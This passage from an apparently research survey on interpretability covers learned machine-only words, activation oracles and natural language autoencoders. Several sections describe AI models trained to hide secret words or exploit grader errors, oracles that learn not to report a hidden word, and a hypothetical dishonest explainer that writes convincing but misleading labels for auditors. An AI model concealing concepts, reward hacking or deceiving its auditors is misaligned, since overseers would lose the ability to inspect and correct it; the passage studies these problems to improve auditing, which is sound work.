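of the gap. It also worked on a different and stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. (People may not find this one completely opaque, since a short answer does lack a lot.)

For seven concepts, the main experiment measured how much of the same gap the new word and its definitions each closed. Gemini wrote the longer definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word.

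| Answers that are or do this | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Use "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuse | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A longer definition often worked about as well as the word itself, so Gemma could put much of what it had learned into English. Its synonyms were less impressive, because they apparently described a new word's starting point rather than what training had added. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and when asked for its synonyms, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

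The 127% figure for wrong answers points to a weakness in the test. The definition called for replies made of random words or strings of characters rather than complete sentences. A judge would rate such gibberish as very wrong, even though it is different from a plausible error. Plug-in evaluation measures one chosen effect, so a definition of a neighbouring concept can pass, much as "company invoices" did.

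All seven concepts also had ordinary names from the start. The closest to a nameless concept was in a separate experiment, where Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for that quality. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the quality, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This is good evidence that a word can convey a concept from a stronger model to a weaker one. The experiment didn't test whether anyone could say what the word meant.

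### Describing activations in sentences

Another approach is to train a language model to read activations directly, without a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, using about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions the subject model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were about which words came just before or after the activation.

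One test of the oracles used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They had never seen activations from a specially trained model, and the secret did not appear in the text, so the oracles had learned to do more than their training tasks. But the secrets were words like "moon" and "gold", which the oracles already knew.

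Oracles also have problems with hallucination and vagueness, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), and four changes to the training improved their abilities only marginally. Another difficulty is that the reader model may simply reproduce the text that the subject model was processing, which reveals nothing about how that model interpreted it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem, called text inversion, as the usual objection to such methods.

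An oracle needs training examples with known answers, and researchers cannot write those for a concept they lack. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement by using two models. The verbalizer describes an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Both models start as copies of the subject model.

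That reward doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on text summaries written by Claude, then penalising it for moving too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it probably also makes the verbalizer describe unfamiliar concepts in familiar phrases. Some of the garbled text may have described unnamed concepts more accurately.

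The finished descriptions carry real information. Translating them into French or shuffling their points barely affected the reconstruction, so the two models were not relying on a code hidden in the wording. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to "mouse" and used the difference to change its activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nobody knows how much of the rest is fine detail and how much is hard to put into words.

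In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named an invented Oxford study that its training text never mentioned. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. It had learned about those errors from documents describing the study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text as the verbalizer had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind them.

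However, the verbalizer began as a copy of a model that had read about the study in plain English. It could express something absent from its own training text because the subject model already had words for it. A model might have no words for a concept it develops by trial and error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be "unverbalizable", and give the example of a hidden trigger that a model can't describe but other tools can detect.

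### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Suppose all the accounts with circular payments in the training data belong to shipping firms. The verbalizer could write "accounts of a shipping firm", and the reconstructor could learn to add the direction for circular payments whenever it reads those words. The reconstruction would be excellent, but an auditor reading the description would learn nothing about the payments.

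The available evidence fits this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Simple probes still classified the same activations better, and Chalnev concluded that the 95.7% result did not show the descriptions were good.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal things that Qwen3 8B recognises but reports poorly, such as a writer's native language or the period of a book. They worded the same question in 32 ways, and with almost every wording Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But as training went on, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and about the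 methods behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems, while the reconstruction kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing then added a judge model that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. A short period of training with the judge made the descriptions more accurate, but longer training made them vague. The judge can also check only claims that it can compare with the text, so it cannot verify a statement about a concept that neither it nor the text expresses.

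### Reading a model that has changed

A verbalizer or oracle built for one model may have to be used on its successor, which raises the same problem as reusing a dictionary. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that verbalizers still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their models, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test on models trained to conceal a word, in which unchanged verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. Both studies tested small changes to existing models rather than new generations of models.

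Retraining the reader on the new model can make it worse at naming a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. For one group of these models, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word, and only 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still find the word inside this last set of oracles, which had learned not to say it. This blind spot is especially worrying because it affects the concept an auditor is looking for.

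### Whether a stronger explainer would help

OpenAI's 2023 scores suggest that stronger explainers write better labels, and some apparent gaps disappear with a better reader. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 could judge a writer's native language or the period of a book from the text far more accurately than Qwen could, so a description of Opus's activations would add less to what Opus can already tell from the text. A strong enough explainer might also have the unfamiliar concept itself, and could then at least identify what it has to describe.

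Training on existing labels can waste that advantage. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a system that learns from such labels and then labels a latent from its direction alone. Nothing in this training encourages the system to use new terms when the existing ones do not fit.

A strong explainer can also make the scores less informative. If one strong model writes the label, another predicts activations from it, and both have a concept that people lack, a short, odd phrase may be enough for the second model to predict well. "Lack answers" worked as a phrase for short answers in both Gemma and Gemini, but a person who read it as a label might never guess that meaning. A high score would then show that the label works between two models, not that an auditor can understand it.

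An explainer may also be dishonest. If it understands both the latent and its audience, it could write whatever they would find convincing, as the human simulator does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may be more trustworthy than the models they describe, because training rewards them for capturing as much of the activation as possible. But that reward favours only what helps reconstruction, so it won't discourage omissions that barely affect reconstruction. Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in a different kind of reader, but their result shows that a reader can leave out something important without any intention to deceive.

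Researchers can reduce the need for trust by having people, or a weaker model, make the predictions. If a strong model scores 0.9 with a label and people score 0.3 with the same words, the label conveys something to the model that people do not get from it. The honest course is then to mark the latent "unknown" and study its examples. If people also score 0.9, they have understood the label, but it may still be wrong outside the test passages. A deceptive explainer could more easily hide a concept if it chose those passages itself.
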